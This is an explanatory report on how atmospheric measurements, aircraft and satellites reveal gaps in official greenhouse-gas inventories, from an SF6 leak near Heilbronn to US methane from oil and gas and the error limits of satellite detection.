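In 2020 a group at Goethe University Frankfurt happened to notice unusual SF6 readings at its Taunus Observatory, on a hill north-west of the city. The station recorded higher concentrations than any other in its European network, and its readings were highest when the wind came from the south. Air samples from Karlsruhe, further south, contained even more SF6. The German Environment Agency funded a closer study, partly because similar measurements had helped expose the illegal CFC-11 plants in China, according to Industry Decarbonization.

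Engel and Meixner (2026), in *Climate Neutrality by 2050*, describe the inversion. They used data from 22 European stations and InTEM, a system that the UK's weather service, the Met Office, developed. The starting guess spread Germany's emissions evenly over the country, so the hotspot in the south-west came from the measurements and not from the guess. The results, in tonnes of SF6 a year, were:

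| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's report to the UN | 132 | 113 | 88 | – |
| Inversion, all of Germany | 112 ± 26 | 118 ± 20 | 93 ± 19 | 89 ± 15 |
| Inversion, area around Heilbronn | 59 ± 16 | 35 ± 13 | 32 ± 12 | 29 ± 11 |
| Same area, without German stations | 32 ± 24 | 47 ± 20 | 41 ± 18 | 2 ± 17 |

Without data from the German stations, the hotspot is much less certain, and in 2023 it disappears. A separate group using a different inversion model and different weather data also found the hotspot but estimated only about 30 tonnes in 2020 and 17 in 2021, so the emissions could be half of InTEM's estimate. Even 17 tonnes would be about 300 times what the factory declared for 2023, so this disagreement hardly matters for judging the declaration.

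Germany's inventory total for SF6 roughly matched the inversion throughout, even though the inventory left out the Heilbronn source and attributed most emissions to the scrapping of old soundproof windows. A regulator who compared only the national totals would have had no reason to visit Bad Wimpfen. Engel and Meixner suggest that the inventory overestimates emissions from the windows, which offsets the missing source, though they stress how uncertain both methods are. If they are right, more gas than expected remains in the windows and will escape later.

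The inversion alone could not connect the hotspot to the factory. The area in the table is a square about 130 kilometres across that also contains Stuttgart, and this kind of inversion cannot pinpoint a single facility. The researchers made the connection by noting that Europe's only known SF6 production and recycling plant lies inside the square. Baden-Württemberg's environment ministry at first said the study was not specific enough to blame the plant and suggested other sources in the region, according to osna.fm's *Suspected Leak of Powerful Greenhouse Gas Detected in Southern Germany*. That objection was fair if only the atmospheric evidence is considered.

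The ministry's position changed after *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster ZDF named the factory in December 2025. Susanne Bay, the responsible regional official, said that consultations with Solvay, the university and an independent testing institute had shown "almost beyond doubt" that the site released drastically more SF6 than reported. The gas was escaping at several points in the plant, which made the problem harder to fix than a single leak. The ministry also said that emissions had fallen by 86% in September 2025 but were still above the limit it had ordered. If they started at 30 tonnes a year, about 4 tonnes a year would remain.

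Solvay told reporters that it had taken "all necessary, scientifically based measures" to assess and monitor the situation, but did not say how much gas had leaked. It also challenged the state's orders in court. For most years between 2014 and 2022, the company had declared exactly 60 kilograms, noting that it had measured this value in the first year and calculated it afterwards. For 2024, by which time it knew of the university's findings, it declared 310 kilograms, still about a hundredth of the estimate. Solvay did not answer Industry Decarbonization's questions about these entries. The entries suggest that nobody had checked the calculation against the plant for years, but they don't show whether anyone at the company knew the true figure.

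The researchers alerted the authorities in 2023, or in early 2024 according to Clean Energy Wire's *NGO demands clarity on major industrial greenhouse gas source in southern Germany*, and the state issued its orders about two years later, in November 2025. German law sets no specific limit for SF6, and officials said they could not intervene without clear data on the plant's emissions. They also could not close the plant, because the law allows that only when there is an immediate danger, and the harm from SF6 is long-term. Spiegelsberger (2026), in *Nach Protest gegen Solvay*, wrote for the campaign group Umweltinstitut München in September 2026 that the state had responded but the leaks were still not fully closed.

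### Reports that were too high

British scientists found that the UK government was overreporting emissions of HFC-134a, the refrigerant in many car air conditioners. *Re-Evaluation of the UK's HFC-134a Emissions Inventory Based on Atmospheric Observations* (Say, Manning and colleagues, 2016) estimated the country's emissions for 1995 to 2012 by inversion. By 2010 the official figure was almost twice this estimate, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. The most likely cause was the inventory's assumptions about how much refrigerant cars lose and how often garages refill their air conditioners.

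A government has little reason to exaggerate its own emissions, so this was almost certainly an honest mistake. If it had underreported them by the same amount, the error could have looked like concealment.

The UK makes this comparison routinely. The Met Office runs InTEM on readings from Mace Head, on the Irish coast, and from tall masts in Britain, and the government includes the results in its yearly inventory submission to the UN. If the atmospheric estimate persistently differs from the official figure, compilers re-examine their emission factors rather than adopt the atmospheric estimate. When they change a factor, they also recalculate earlier years so that the correction doesn't look like a real cut in emissions.

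Finding a gap between atmospheric estimates and reported emissions does not quickly lead to a corrected inventory. *Evidence of a recent decline in UK emissions of hydrofluorocarbons* (Manning et al., 2021) puts the UK's total emissions of these gases in 2008–2018 at 73% of the inventory figure (range 62–83%). Compilers can use an inversion to identify which gas's figure is wrong, but they still need data from garages, supermarkets and scrapyards to find out which assumption to change.

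Switzerland also submits atmospheric checks with its inventory, mainly using measurements from Jungfraujoch, a high Alpine station. For methane, the check largely confirmed the official figure. *Validation of the Swiss methane emission inventory by atmospheric observations and inverse modelling* (Henne et al., 2016) estimated emissions of 196,000 ± 18,000 tonnes for 2013, against 206,000 ± 33,000 in the inventory. Germany has been slower to include such results in its reports. The German Environment Agency planned to account for the Heilbronn source in its early 2026 submission, several years after the Taunus readings first looked odd.

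## Oil and gas methane: aircraft and satellites against official inventories, 2013 to 2024

Methane is harder to trace to a source than SF6 or HFC-23 because it comes from so many places, including cattle, landfills, coal mines, wetlands, and oil and gas wells. The United States alone had more than 800,000 active onshore oil and gas wells in 2019, according to *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* (Omara and colleagues, 2022). A global total can't separate these sources, so researchers have mostly compared inventories with measurements for one country or one producing region (a basin) at a time. They often express the result as a loss rate, the methane that escapes as a share of the gas produced.

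### National estimates, 2013 to 2018

*Anthropogenic emissions of methane in the United States* (Miller, Wofsy and colleagues, 2013) estimated total US methane emissions from human activity at about 1.5 times EPA's figure, for which EPA had given an uncertainty of 13%. The team used 12,694 air measurements from 2007 and 2008, taken from aircraft and from flasks filled on tall towers. Like the researchers who traced CFC-11, they ran a weather model backwards from each measurement. They took maps of people, livestock and industry from EDGAR, a global emissions database that the European Commission's research centre helps to compile, but used the air measurements to set the emission rates.

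Much of that gap came from sources other than oil and gas. Emissions from livestock and manure were nearly twice EPA's estimate. To isolate oil and gas in Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas, the team subtracted emissions that followed the pattern of people or livestock. The remainder was 4.9 ± 2.6 times EDGAR's figure for oil and gas there, or about two to seven times. Methane over Texas and Oklahoma also rose and fell closely with propane, which comes from wells but not from cows or landfills, and this supported the attribution to oil and gas. EPA had recently lowered its estimate for the natural gas industry by 25–30%.

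*Methane Leaks from North American Natural Gas Systems* (Brandt, Heath and colleagues, 2014) reviewed twenty years of literature, including more than 200 studies according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *America's leaky natural gas system needs a fix, study finds*. National-scale measurements put methane emissions from all sources at about 1.5 times EPA's total. Brandt and colleagues also warned against extrapolating from the worst regions. A few field campaigns had found very high leak rates, but if the whole gas industry leaked that much, its emissions alone would exceed the entire gap between the national measurements and EPA's total.

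Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, scaled up measurements of whole facilities to the country and checked them against aircraft data from areas that produce about 30% of US gas. They estimated that oil and gas emitted 13 ± 2 million tonnes of methane in 2015, equal to 2.3% of gas production and about 60% above EPA's inventory. Omara and colleagues note that EPA later lowered its estimate for 2015, which widened the gap to 70%.

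### Why the inventories ran low

Brandt and colleagues found several faults in the samples behind EPA's emission factors. Many of the measurements dated from the 1990s, before companies combined hydraulic fracturing with horizontal drilling on a large scale. Measuring emissions is expensive, so the samples were small, and many of the factors had uncertainties of more than 100%. Engineers could also measure only at sites whose owners agreed, and those owners may well have run cleaner sites than the rest.

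Small samples are especially unreliable for methane because its emissions are heavy-tailed, meaning a few sources account for most of the total. Engineers checked about 75,000 points at gas processing plants for leaks and found that about eight of them, or 0.01%, accounted for roughly 60% of the leaked gas.

Suppose a region has 1,000 sites, of which 990 emit 1 kilogram an hour and ten emit 100, so the true average is about 2. An engineer who measures 30 sites at random has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of missing all ten large emitters. The resulting emission factor, or average per site, is then 1, half the true value. If the sample includes one large emitter, the factor is 4.3, more than twice the true value, and the engineer may be tempted to discard that reading as a fluke. The errors would cancel out over many samples, but an inventory usually relies on a single sample, which is much more likely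 to be too low than too high.

Factors for individual components also leave out failures. *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions* (Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues, 2017) added up simulated emissions from every component on gas production sites in the Barnett Shale in Texas, and the total was only two-thirds of what other teams had measured at whole sites. Some routine operations, such as clearing liquid from a well, release a lot of gas, but they happen less than a tenth as often as needed to explain the high readings. The paper concluded that malfunctions made up the difference. A stuck valve, for instance, can send gas into an oil tank, which then vents it for days.

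Canada's federal inventory had the same weakness, according to *Methane emissions from upstream oil and gas production in Canada are underestimated*. The researchers instead measured whole sites in Alberta and calculated an emission factor for each type of site and region, so the averages included unusual emissions as well as ordinary ones.

### The Permian basin and the largest releases

The Permian basin, in western Texas and south-eastern New Mexico, produces more than 30% of US oil. *Quantifying methane emissions from the largest oil-producing basin in the United States from space* (Zhang et al., 2020) used satellite measurements from May 2018 to March 2019 and an atmospheric inversion to estimate the basin's methane emissions from oil and gas at 2.7 ± 0.5 million tonnes a year. This was more than twice the bottom-up figure and the highest yet reported for a US oil or gas region. *Satellites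 find highest U.S. methane emissions ever recorded* (Anchondo, 2020) gives the loss rate as 3.7% of gas production.

*Quantifying Regional Methane Emissions in the New Mexico Permian Basin with a Comprehensive Aerial Survey* (Chen and colleagues, 2022) covered the New Mexico side in far more detail. Between October 2018 and January 2020, aircraft repeatedly visited more than 90% of the area's roughly 26,000 active wells, making about 98,000 well-site visits. The researchers estimated methane emissions of 194 tonnes an hour (range 126 to 266), or 9.4% of gas production. Half of the observed emissions came from sources that averaged more than 308 kilograms an hour. A survey of a few hundred sites could easily have missed most of these sources.

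The two Permian estimates are hard to reconcile. At 194 tonnes an hour, the New Mexico side alone would emit 1.7 million tonnes a year, well over half of what Zhang's team found for the whole basin. The Salata Institute's *Seasonality and Declining Intensity of Methane Emissions* summarises a later satellite inversion, which gave New Mexico a loss rate of 4.5% at the start of its 2019–2023 record, about half the aerial figure. An inversion tends to stay near its starting guess, and daytime flights may catch maintenance work that stops at night, so the true rate could lie between the two. Both rates are several times the national average of about 1% that EPA's inventory implied.

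*Global assessment of oil and gas methane ultra-emitters* (Lauvaux et al., 2022) used satellite images from 2019 and 2020 to identify hundreds of methane releases worldwide of roughly 25 tonnes an hour or more. Many were over Turkmenistan, Russia, the United States, Iran, Kazakhstan and Algeria. Together they added up to about 8 million tonnes a year, equivalent to 8–12% of the world's methane from oil and gas production. Official inventories generally left them out because they came from equipment failures and maintenance, for which the inventories had no category.

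### The Kazakhstan blowout

On 9 June 2023, a well in the Karaturun East field in south-western Kazakhstan blew out during exploratory drilling, caught fire and burned for more than six months. *Multisatellite Data Depicts a Record-Breaking Methane Leak from a Well Blowout* (Guanter et al., 2024) estimates that about 130,000 tonnes of methane escaped unburned. The leak averaged about 27 tonnes an hour, and the total was about 1% of Alvarez's estimate of methane emissions from the US oil and gas industry in 2015.

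The well's owner, Buzachi Neft, denied that a substantial amount of methane had leaked. It told the BBC in early 2024 that the well held very little gas, that any methane would have burned as it came out, and that the white plumes were water vapour. There may well have been water vapour, since crews were pumping water into the well, but it can't explain the satellite measurements, because methane and water absorb infrared light in different patterns. Several satellites with different instruments detected the methane plume more than 100 times between June and December.

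The case was unusually easy to judge because everyone agreed where the source was and when the accident began. The estimate of the amount released is less certain, by roughly a quarter either way, but even the low end, near 100,000 tonnes, contradicts the company's account. The company may not have known how much was escaping, because measuring gas from a burning crater at ground level is dangerous and difficult.

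### One million aerial measurements

*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 aerial campaigns flown over six US regions between 2017 and 2021. Those regions produced 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. New England News Collaborative (2024) puts the total at 986,238 measurements, many of them from repeat visits to the same sites.

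Aircraft at that height can detect only fairly large leaks, so the team estimated the rest by simulating emissions from ordinary sites, using measurements that other researchers had made on the ground. To avoid counting any leak twice, the team used the aircraft measurements above a cutoff size and the simulated emissions below it.

The choice of simulation affects the estimated total even when the aircraft finds every large leak. Suppose an aircraft surveys 1,000 sites and finds ten that each emit 300 kilograms of methane an hour, or 3,000 in all. If the simulation assigns the other 990 sites an average of 2 kilograms an hour, they add 1,980, for a total of 4,980. If those sites really average 3 kilograms, the true total is 5,970, about 20% higher.

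Losses ranged from 0.75% of gas production in a productive, gas-rich region to 9.63% in a fast-growing oil region, the New Mexico side of the Permian. The average for the six regions, weighted by production, was 2.95% (range 2.79–3.14%), about three times the 1.01% in EPA's inventory. Together they emitted about 6.2 million tonnes of methane a year, and the lost gas was worth roughly $1 billion. These figures are from the original paper; the team has since issued a correction with new data and code.

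In 11 of the 15 surveys, between 0.05% and 1.66% of well sites produced more than half of all well-site emissions. Pipelines, compressor stations and processing plants contributed 18–57% of a region's total emissions. Sherwin told the Los Angeles Times that fixing roughly 1% of sites would deal with about half of the emissions in most cases (*US energy industry methane emissions are triple what government thinks, study finds*, 2024).

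Some researchers doubt that emissions are so concentrated. Ritesh Gautam of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a US environmental group that runs its own methane surveys, told the earth-science magazine Eos that methods like Sherwin's may underestimate small sources. In an inventory built mostly from ground measurements, facilities that emit less than 100 kilograms an hour account for 60–86% of emissions, depending on the basin. Sherwin agreed that the true total was probably higher than his team's estimate, because the team had made cautious assumptions about small sources. If small sources do emit more, the gap between measured emissions and EPA's figures is wider, and fixing a few sites would do less to close it.

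The average of 2.95% covers only the six regions, so it isn't a national loss rate like EPA's 1.01%. Those regions produced about half of US oil but under a third of US gas, and oil fields, where gas is often a by-product, tend to lose a larger share of it.

### MethaneAIR and the choice of official figure

EDF reported in 2024 that oil and gas producers were emitting over four times what EPA estimated for the same areas (*New Data Show U.S. Oil & Gas Methane Emissions Over Four Times Higher*). The data came from MethaneAIR, a spectrometer on a small jet that flies at about 12 kilometres and maps some 10,000 square kilometres in two hours. *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production using MethaneAIR measurements* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) contains the full analysis, which covers more than 30 flights between June and October 2023 over 12 basins that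 account for 70% of onshore production in the lower 48 states.

MethaneAIR can measure the combined emissions of many small sources as well as individual large ones. The researchers first estimated each plume above about 200 kilograms an hour and subtracted its methane from the map. They then used an inversion to estimate the remaining emissions from each square kilometre, and added the plumes back. Subtracting their best estimate for farms, landfills and coal mines left 7.9 million tonnes a year from oil and gas, nearly five times EPA's figure of 1.6 million for the same areas.

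Yet MethaneAIR's loss rate, 1.6%, is much lower than the 2.95% that Sherwin's team found. The ratio is higher because the official figure is so much lower:

| | Measured loss rate | EPA's loss rate | Ratio | Area of EPA's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues | 2.3% | about 1.4% | 1.6 | Whole country |
| Sherwin and colleagues | 2.95% | 1.01% | 2.9 | Whole country |
| MacKay and colleagues | 1.6% | 0.4% | over 4 | The 12 measured areas |

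EPA's regional map places only 21% of onshore oil and gas methane in the areas that MethaneAIR measured, although those areas account for 70% of production. For the rest of the country, the map implies a loss rate of 3.6%. MacKay and colleagues suggest that the emission factors are partly responsible. A per-well factor assigns high emissions to areas with many wells, even if those wells are old and produce little, and underestimates emissions in basins where fewer wells produce a great deal.

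A rough calculation with these figures gives a fairer national comparison. EPA's total for the onshore lower 48 states was 7.7 million tonnes, including 6.1 million from areas MethaneAIR did not measure. If EPA is right about those areas, adding MethaneAIR's 7.9 million for the measured areas gives 14 million, or 1.8 times EPA's total. If the unmeasured areas instead lose gas at the same 1.6% rate as the measured ones, they emit about 2.7 million tonnes, and the national ratio is 1.4. Alvarez's ratio of 1.6 falls between the two. The ratio of nearly five shows that EPA's map is badly wrong for the main producing basins, but it does not apply to the national inventory.

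EPA's map was for 2020 and the MethaneAIR flights were in 2023, but changes in production are unlikely to explain such large differences. The season may matter more, because MethaneAIR flew from June to October and the satellite record in the Salata Institute's summary shows Permian emissions about 50% higher in winter than in summer. For the Permian at least, MethaneAIR's yearly figure could be too low by perhaps a fifth.

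### Where the official figures held up

Sherwin's team measured emissions about equal to or below EPA's estimates in the parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado it covered, according to Technology Networks' *Methane emissions from US fossil fuel facilities are nearly three times higher*. The loss rate was under 1% in Pennsylvania and slightly over 1% in eastern Colorado, although companies in eastern Colorado also produce a lot of oil. Eos attributes the differences between regions to factors including what a field produces and how productive its wells are.

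*Observation-derived 2010-2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities from US oil and gas fields* (Lu and colleagues, 2023) used satellite data and found that US oil and gas methane emissions averaged 14.8 million tonnes a year over the decade, 70% above EPA's latest estimate. Canada's emissions were 67% above its national report, and Mexico's were 50% above. But official inventories were not too low for the Marcellus, a gas-only field largely under Pennsylvania, or for Mexico's offshore Sureste oil field. Emissions from the onshore Sureste field were well above the official figure.

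MethaneAIR found higher oil and gas emissions than EPA estimated in every basin it measured, from 1.3 times EPA's figure in the Barnett to 7.9 times in the Greater Green River basin, mostly in Wyoming. The MethaneAIR and Sherwin studies probably agree about actual emissions in the Appalachian basin, which includes the Marcellus, since both found loss rates below 1%. Sherwin's team seems to have compared its result with EPA's national rate of about 1%, while MacKay and colleagues used EPA's much lower estimate for the basin itself. An operator there could therefore accurately say that the region does better than the national inventory implies, even though a critic would be right that its emissions exceed the official local figure.

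A basin can lose a small share of its gas and still emit a lot of methane. The Appalachian and Haynesville basins lost less than 1% of their gas but were among the three largest emitters, because they produce so much. The Uinta and Piceance basins, which have many ageing wells that produce little, lost more than 7%.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

EDF's satellite, MethaneSAT, extended these measurements to 45 regions that produce half of the world's onshore oil and gas. It collected data from May 2024 until EDF lost contact with it in June 2025 (Inside Climate News, *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*). Emissions were on average 50% above official estimates (Oil & Gas Watch, *Data from satellite tracking methane releases shows that emissions surpass what's officially recorded*, 2026). That gap is far smaller than the one MethaneAIR measured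 in the main US basins, and the average could easily include regions where the official figure was about right.

James East and colleagues have used satellite data to estimate methane emissions for 161 countries. The Salata Institute's *Worldwide Inference of National Methane Emissions by Inversion of Satellite Observations* (2025) explains that they used governments' own reports to the UN as the starting guess. A large gap between estimate and report is therefore more informative than a close match.

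Repeated satellite measurements of the Permian can now show change over time as well as the gap with official inventories. Between 2019 and 2023, the basin's loss rate fell from 5.2% to 3.2%, and New Mexico's from 4.5% to 2.1%, but the basin's total emissions barely changed because production rose so fast. The Environmental Defense Fund's *MethaneSAT observations reveal lower methane intensity* reports about 1.2% for New Mexico and 3.1% for Texas, based on satellite passes in 2024 and 2025. Even in New Mexico, *Duration of super-emitting oil and gas methane sources* (2026) reports that an aerial survey in spring 2024 found more than 500 sources above 100 kilograms an hour, about 300 of which were emitting on more than one day.

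## What aerial and satellite methane surveys miss

The surveys that showed official methane inventories to be too low also have errors. Satellites can't detect small leaks, which makes the surveys' totals too low. Other errors, such as those from flying only by day, may make the totals too high. Errors that hardly affect an estimate for a whole basin can make an estimate for a single site nearly worthless.

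### From a plume to an emission rate

The spectrometers that map methane plumes measure sunlight reflected off the ground and back up through the air. Methane absorbs some of this light at certain wavelengths, such as those between 2,200 and 2,400 nanometres. Software compares each pixel with its surroundings and calculates how much extra methane would explain the missing light.

Instruments differ greatly in how finely they separate wavelengths of light. GHGSat, a Canadian company that builds satellites to detect methane, resolves features 0.3 nanometres wide. Sentinel-2, a European system for mapping land, records bands about 200 nanometres wide, so a slightly dark pixel could mean methane or darker soil.

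Adding up the extra methane in all the plume's pixels gives its excess mass, which specialists call the integrated mass enhancement (IME). As before, analysts multiply this mass by the wind speed (U) and divide by the plume's length (L):

Q = IME × U / L

L/U is roughly the time the gas takes to drift the length of the plume, so the formula divides the plume's mass by the time the gas took to come out.

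Analysts differ over which wind speed and length to use. Carbon Mapper, a US non-profit organisation that publishes satellite and aircraft data, uses the wind ten metres above the ground and the plume's greatest length, cut off at 2.5 kilometres (Duren, Cusworth and colleagues, 2025, *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system*). *Quantifying methane point sources from fine-scale (GHGSat) satellite observation* (Varon) sets out a method that uses the square root of the plume's area as the length and a lower "effective" wind speed. Several groups calculate that speed as 0.34 × U₁₀ + 0.44, where U₁₀ is the ten-metre wind in metres a second.

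For a plume 1,000 metres long and 250 metres wide that contains 20 kilograms of extra methane, in a wind of 3 metres a second measured ten metres above the ground, Carbon Mapper's formula gives an emission rate of 216 kilograms an hour and the other formula gives 210. But an analyst who mixed the two, using the ten-metre wind speed with the square root of the plume's area as its length, would get 432.

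The wind is usually the largest source of error, because hardly anyone measures it at the site. Analysts take it from a weather model, and the one Carbon Mapper uses has grid cells 3 kilometres wide in the United States and 9 kilometres elsewhere. Varon estimated that uncertainty about the wind adds an error of about 15% at 7 metres a second and 50% at 2 metres a second. With a precise instrument, all other sources of error add about 5% plus 70 kilograms an hour. Light winds are worse because, under the effective-wind formula, overstating the wind by 1 metre a second makes the emissions estimate 30% too high when the true speed is 2 metres a second, but only 12% too high when it is 7.

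### Detection limits

Wind also dilutes a plume and makes it harder to detect. Duren and colleagues use a formula for the smallest leak that could stand out from the noise in a single pixel. It simplifies to

smallest detectable leak = 2 × σ × m × U × W

where σ is the noise as a share of the methane normally present, m is the normal mass of methane above each square metre of ground (about 10.4 grams), and W is the width of a pixel. With 1% noise, a wind of 3 metres a second and pixels 30 metres wide, the limit is 67 kilograms an hour. With pixels 7 kilometres wide, it is nearly 16 tonnes an hour.

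| Instrument | Pixel size | Time between passes | Detection limit for a single source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI (satellite) | about 7 km | 1 day | about 8,000 kg/h |
| Sentinel-2 | 20 m | 10 days for each satellite | 1,000–5,000 kg/h |
| GHGSat (16 satellites) | 25 m | 1–2 days | 120–180 kg/h |
| Tanager-1 (Carbon Mapper's satellite) | 30 m | about 7 days | 64–126 kg/h |
| MethaneSAT, while it worked | about 100 × 400 m | a few days | about 500 kg/h |
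| AVIRIS-NG and similar aircraft | 3–8 m | depends on the campaign | 10–45 kg/h |
| MethaneAIR (aircraft) | 1 km in the final emissions map | depends on the campaign | about 200 kg/h |

These limits differ in how they are defined and how reliable they are. Blind tests showed that the AVIRIS-type aircraft detect 90% of leaks at 10–45 kilograms an hour. GHGSat's limit of 120 kilograms an hour is the company's own figure for detecting half of leaks, and independent studies suggest 180. Tanager-1's range is calculated, assuming good light and moderate wind. The MethaneSAT figure comes from an unsigned article on the website Live in the Future, so it deserves less trust than the others. The limits for MethaneSAT and MethaneAIR apply only to individual sources, and both can also measure the combined emissions of many small ones.

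Tanager-1's published detections suggest that it misses many leaks above its calculated limit. Small leaks should be much more common than large ones, at least down to 100 kilograms an hour. Yet among 762 plumes from the Permian basin, the satellite found about as many at 200–300 kilograms an hour as at 300–400, and far fewer at 100–200. It probably misses a good share of the leaks below 200–400 kilograms an hour.

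More sensitive satellites usually cover less area. A GHGSat image covers an area about 12 kilometres across, so somebody has to choose the target. Sentinel-2 scans a strip 290 kilometres wide and eventually covers nearly all land, but it detects only very large leaks.

### Blind tests

The best evidence on accuracy comes from tests in which researchers release a measured amount of gas while a satellite passes over. *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such test, run in the Arizona desert in late 2022. Six teams of analysts knew the exact location and the rough maximum release rate, about 1.5 tonnes an hour, but not whether any gas was being released during a particular pass, or how much.

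The teams detected 46 releases and missed 41, and they never reported methane when there was none. Twenty-five of the misses involved Sentinel-2 or Landsat, a similar American land-mapping system. Detection depended as much on the analyst as on the satellite. The company Orbio Earth used Sentinel-2 data to detect every release except one far too small for that system to detect, while a team from Nanjing University detected none with the same data.

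Estimates of emission rates were rougher, with 55% falling within 50% of the true rate and the worst more than four times too high. One company, Maxar, later found that an outdated spectral library had probably inflated all its estimates by a factor of 2.3. Excluding Maxar's estimates, 63% were within 50% of the true rate, compared with 68–80% for aircraft systems that the same research group tested at the site.

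The organisers then gave the teams wind measurements from the site and let them recalculate. The estimates fit the true rates better (R² rose from 0.59 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect), which suggests that wind is a large part of the error. But the teams also became more overconfident. Their 95% ranges contained the true rate only 52% of the time, down from 70% before they had the measured wind.

Researchers at Stanford and the University of Michigan ran a much larger test throughout 2025, with 12 satellite systems and 15 teams. Its results appear in the supplement to *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*. These are some of them:

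| Satellite and team | Releases detected | False alarms when no gas was released |
|---|---|---|
| Tanager-1, Carbon Mapper | 31 of 31 | 0 of 5 |
| GHGSat, GHGSat | 47 of 51 | 1 of 9 |
| Sentinel-2, Orbio Earth | 38 of 50 | 23 of 42 |
| Sentinel-2, Kayrros | 12 of 69 | 0 of 62 |
| Sentinel-2, UN methane observatory | 1 of 63 | 0 of 59 |

Many of the releases were below Sentinel-2's usual detection limit, so analysts had to choose between missing leaks and raising false alarms. The UN's International Methane Emissions Observatory, which alerts governments and companies to leaks, raised no false alarms but detected almost none of the releases. Orbio Earth detected three-quarters of the releases but reported methane in more than half of the images with no release. Its estimates of release rates from Sentinel-2 images were unrelated to the true rates.

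Across the whole test, AI-based methods raised false alarms in 19% of blank images, compared with 4% for other methods. The difference came from Sentinel-2 and Landsat, and the two groups of methods did not differ significantly with the more sensitive satellites.

Even a 4% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in a wide search. If 20 of 1,000 images contain a leak, an analyst with that rate who detects 80% of leaks will report 16 real plumes and about 39 false ones. Carbon Mapper guards against this by publishing a plume only if its analysts can connect it to a plausible source on the ground. In the 2022 images, a highway and a pond near the test site produced signals about as strong as those from some of the real plumes, and analysts who hadn't known where to look might have reported those instead.

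In 2025, the sensitive satellites estimated the size of leaks reasonably well. According to the best-fit lines, GHGSat would on average report a leak of 500 kilograms an hour as about 450, and Carbon Mapper would report it as about 555, although individual estimates varied widely. McManemin, Juéry and colleagues tested eight commercial systems, including satellites, drones and ground monitors, at a site in France and found that they tended to underestimate. So there is no general sign that instruments overestimate individual plumes, even if particular teams do.

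All these tests probably overstate how well the satellites work in routine use. The Arizona site is bright, dry and nearly empty, and everyone knew its coordinates. SRON, a Dutch team, noted that it could sometimes see a faint signal at the release point that it would not have reported in normal work. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) describes an AI model that detected five of seven releases. A sixth appeared on its methane map but fell below the model's threshold for identifying a plume.

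Two of the satellites in the table of detection limits have no blind-test results. TROPOMI can detect only leaks larger than the test equipment can produce. MethaneSAT passed over 12 releases in 2025, but its team submitted no results, and the organisers did not learn why.

### Missing sources, places and hours

Small sources are the largest known omission. Duren and colleagues infer from the aerial survey of nearly a million measurements that sources above 100 kilograms an hour release 20–80% of a US basin's oil and gas methane. The rest comes from smaller sources, which Tanager-1 would mostly miss. Surveys that estimate a regional total therefore have to simulate the small sources or measure their combined emissions, as MethaneAIR does.

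A list of satellite plumes is much less complete than even these figures suggest. Duren and colleagues define completeness as the share of emissions large enough to detect, times the share of the area covered, times the share of leaks active when the satellite passes. If these shares are 50%, 60% and 30%, the satellite finds 9% of total emissions.

Almost all of these instruments need sunlight, so they can't measure at night. Carbon Mapper aims to have Tanager-1 cross the equator between 11 am and 1 pm local time, when the light is best. Emissions from daytime maintenance can therefore inflate survey averages, as they may have done in New Mexico. More midday images would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

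Clouds block a satellite's view, and large pixels make the problem much worse because one small cloud can spoil a whole pixel. Over the Amazon in the rainy season, about 10% of pixels 30 metres wide should be free of cloud, compared with 0.5% of pixels 1 kilometre wide and under 0.1% of those wider than 2 kilometres. TROPOMI, with its 7-kilometre pixels, therefore measures very little in the wet tropics. Tanager-1, which has smaller pixels, found a plume from a Venezuelan oil and gas site through a gap in the clouds about 700 metres wide.

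Snow is dark at the infrared wavelengths these surveys use, and in winter the sun is low at high latitudes, so less light reaches the instrument. In February 2025 the Tanager-1 satellite still found 19 plumes in two images of snow-covered Russian oil and gas fields. The smallest was about 400 kilograms of methane an hour, several times the satellite's calculated detection limit in good light. Two images are too few to establish a detection limit for winter, but smaller leaks could easily have gone undetected.

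Water is dark too, and about 30% of the world's oil and gas comes from offshore. A satellite can measure methane there only by using the sun's reflection, which requires the sun and the satellite to be at the same height in the sky on opposite sides of the target. The usable strip is about 53 kilometres long, compared with up to 443 on land. Carbon Mapper reports that Tanager-1 detected a plume of 25,800 kilograms an hour off Mexico this way in July 2026. But offshore detections may be few only because satellites have few chances to measure there.

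The type of land affects detection even in good weather. Orbio Earth says its detection model may miss plumes below about 600 kilograms an hour in areas like the Permian but is more sensitive in areas like Hassi, in the Algerian desert. A map of detections could therefore make Algeria look worse than Texas even if both leaked equally.

Survey teams also choose where to point their instruments. About 35% of Tanager-1's nearly 17,000 images in its first 11 months came from a priority list of places likely to emit methane. Targeting those places is a sensible way to find leaks, but their average emissions don't represent the whole industry. MethaneAIR's total is more representative because the 12 basins it surveyed account for most US onshore production.

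### Ten sites and one flight

Many large leaks are intermittent. Of the sources that Tanager-1 has detected more than once, only about 30% were emitting in at least half of the satellite's passes. A survey therefore misses many large leaks because they are not emitting at the time.

Suppose ten sites each emit 200 kilograms of methane an hour for 20% of the time and nothing otherwise. Their true combined average is 10 × 200 × 0.2 = 400 kilograms an hour. An aircraft flies over each site once, at a random time, and has a 70% chance of detecting an active leak. It will find 10 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 1.4 plumes on average, for a measured total of 280 kilograms an hour. Dividing by 0.7 corrects for the missed leaks and gives 400, the true average.

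No single survey can produce that answer, because it finds a whole number of plumes:

| Plumes found | Chance | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0 |
| One | 36% | 286 kg/h |
| Two | 26% | 571 kg/h |
| Three or more | 15% | 857 kg/h or more |

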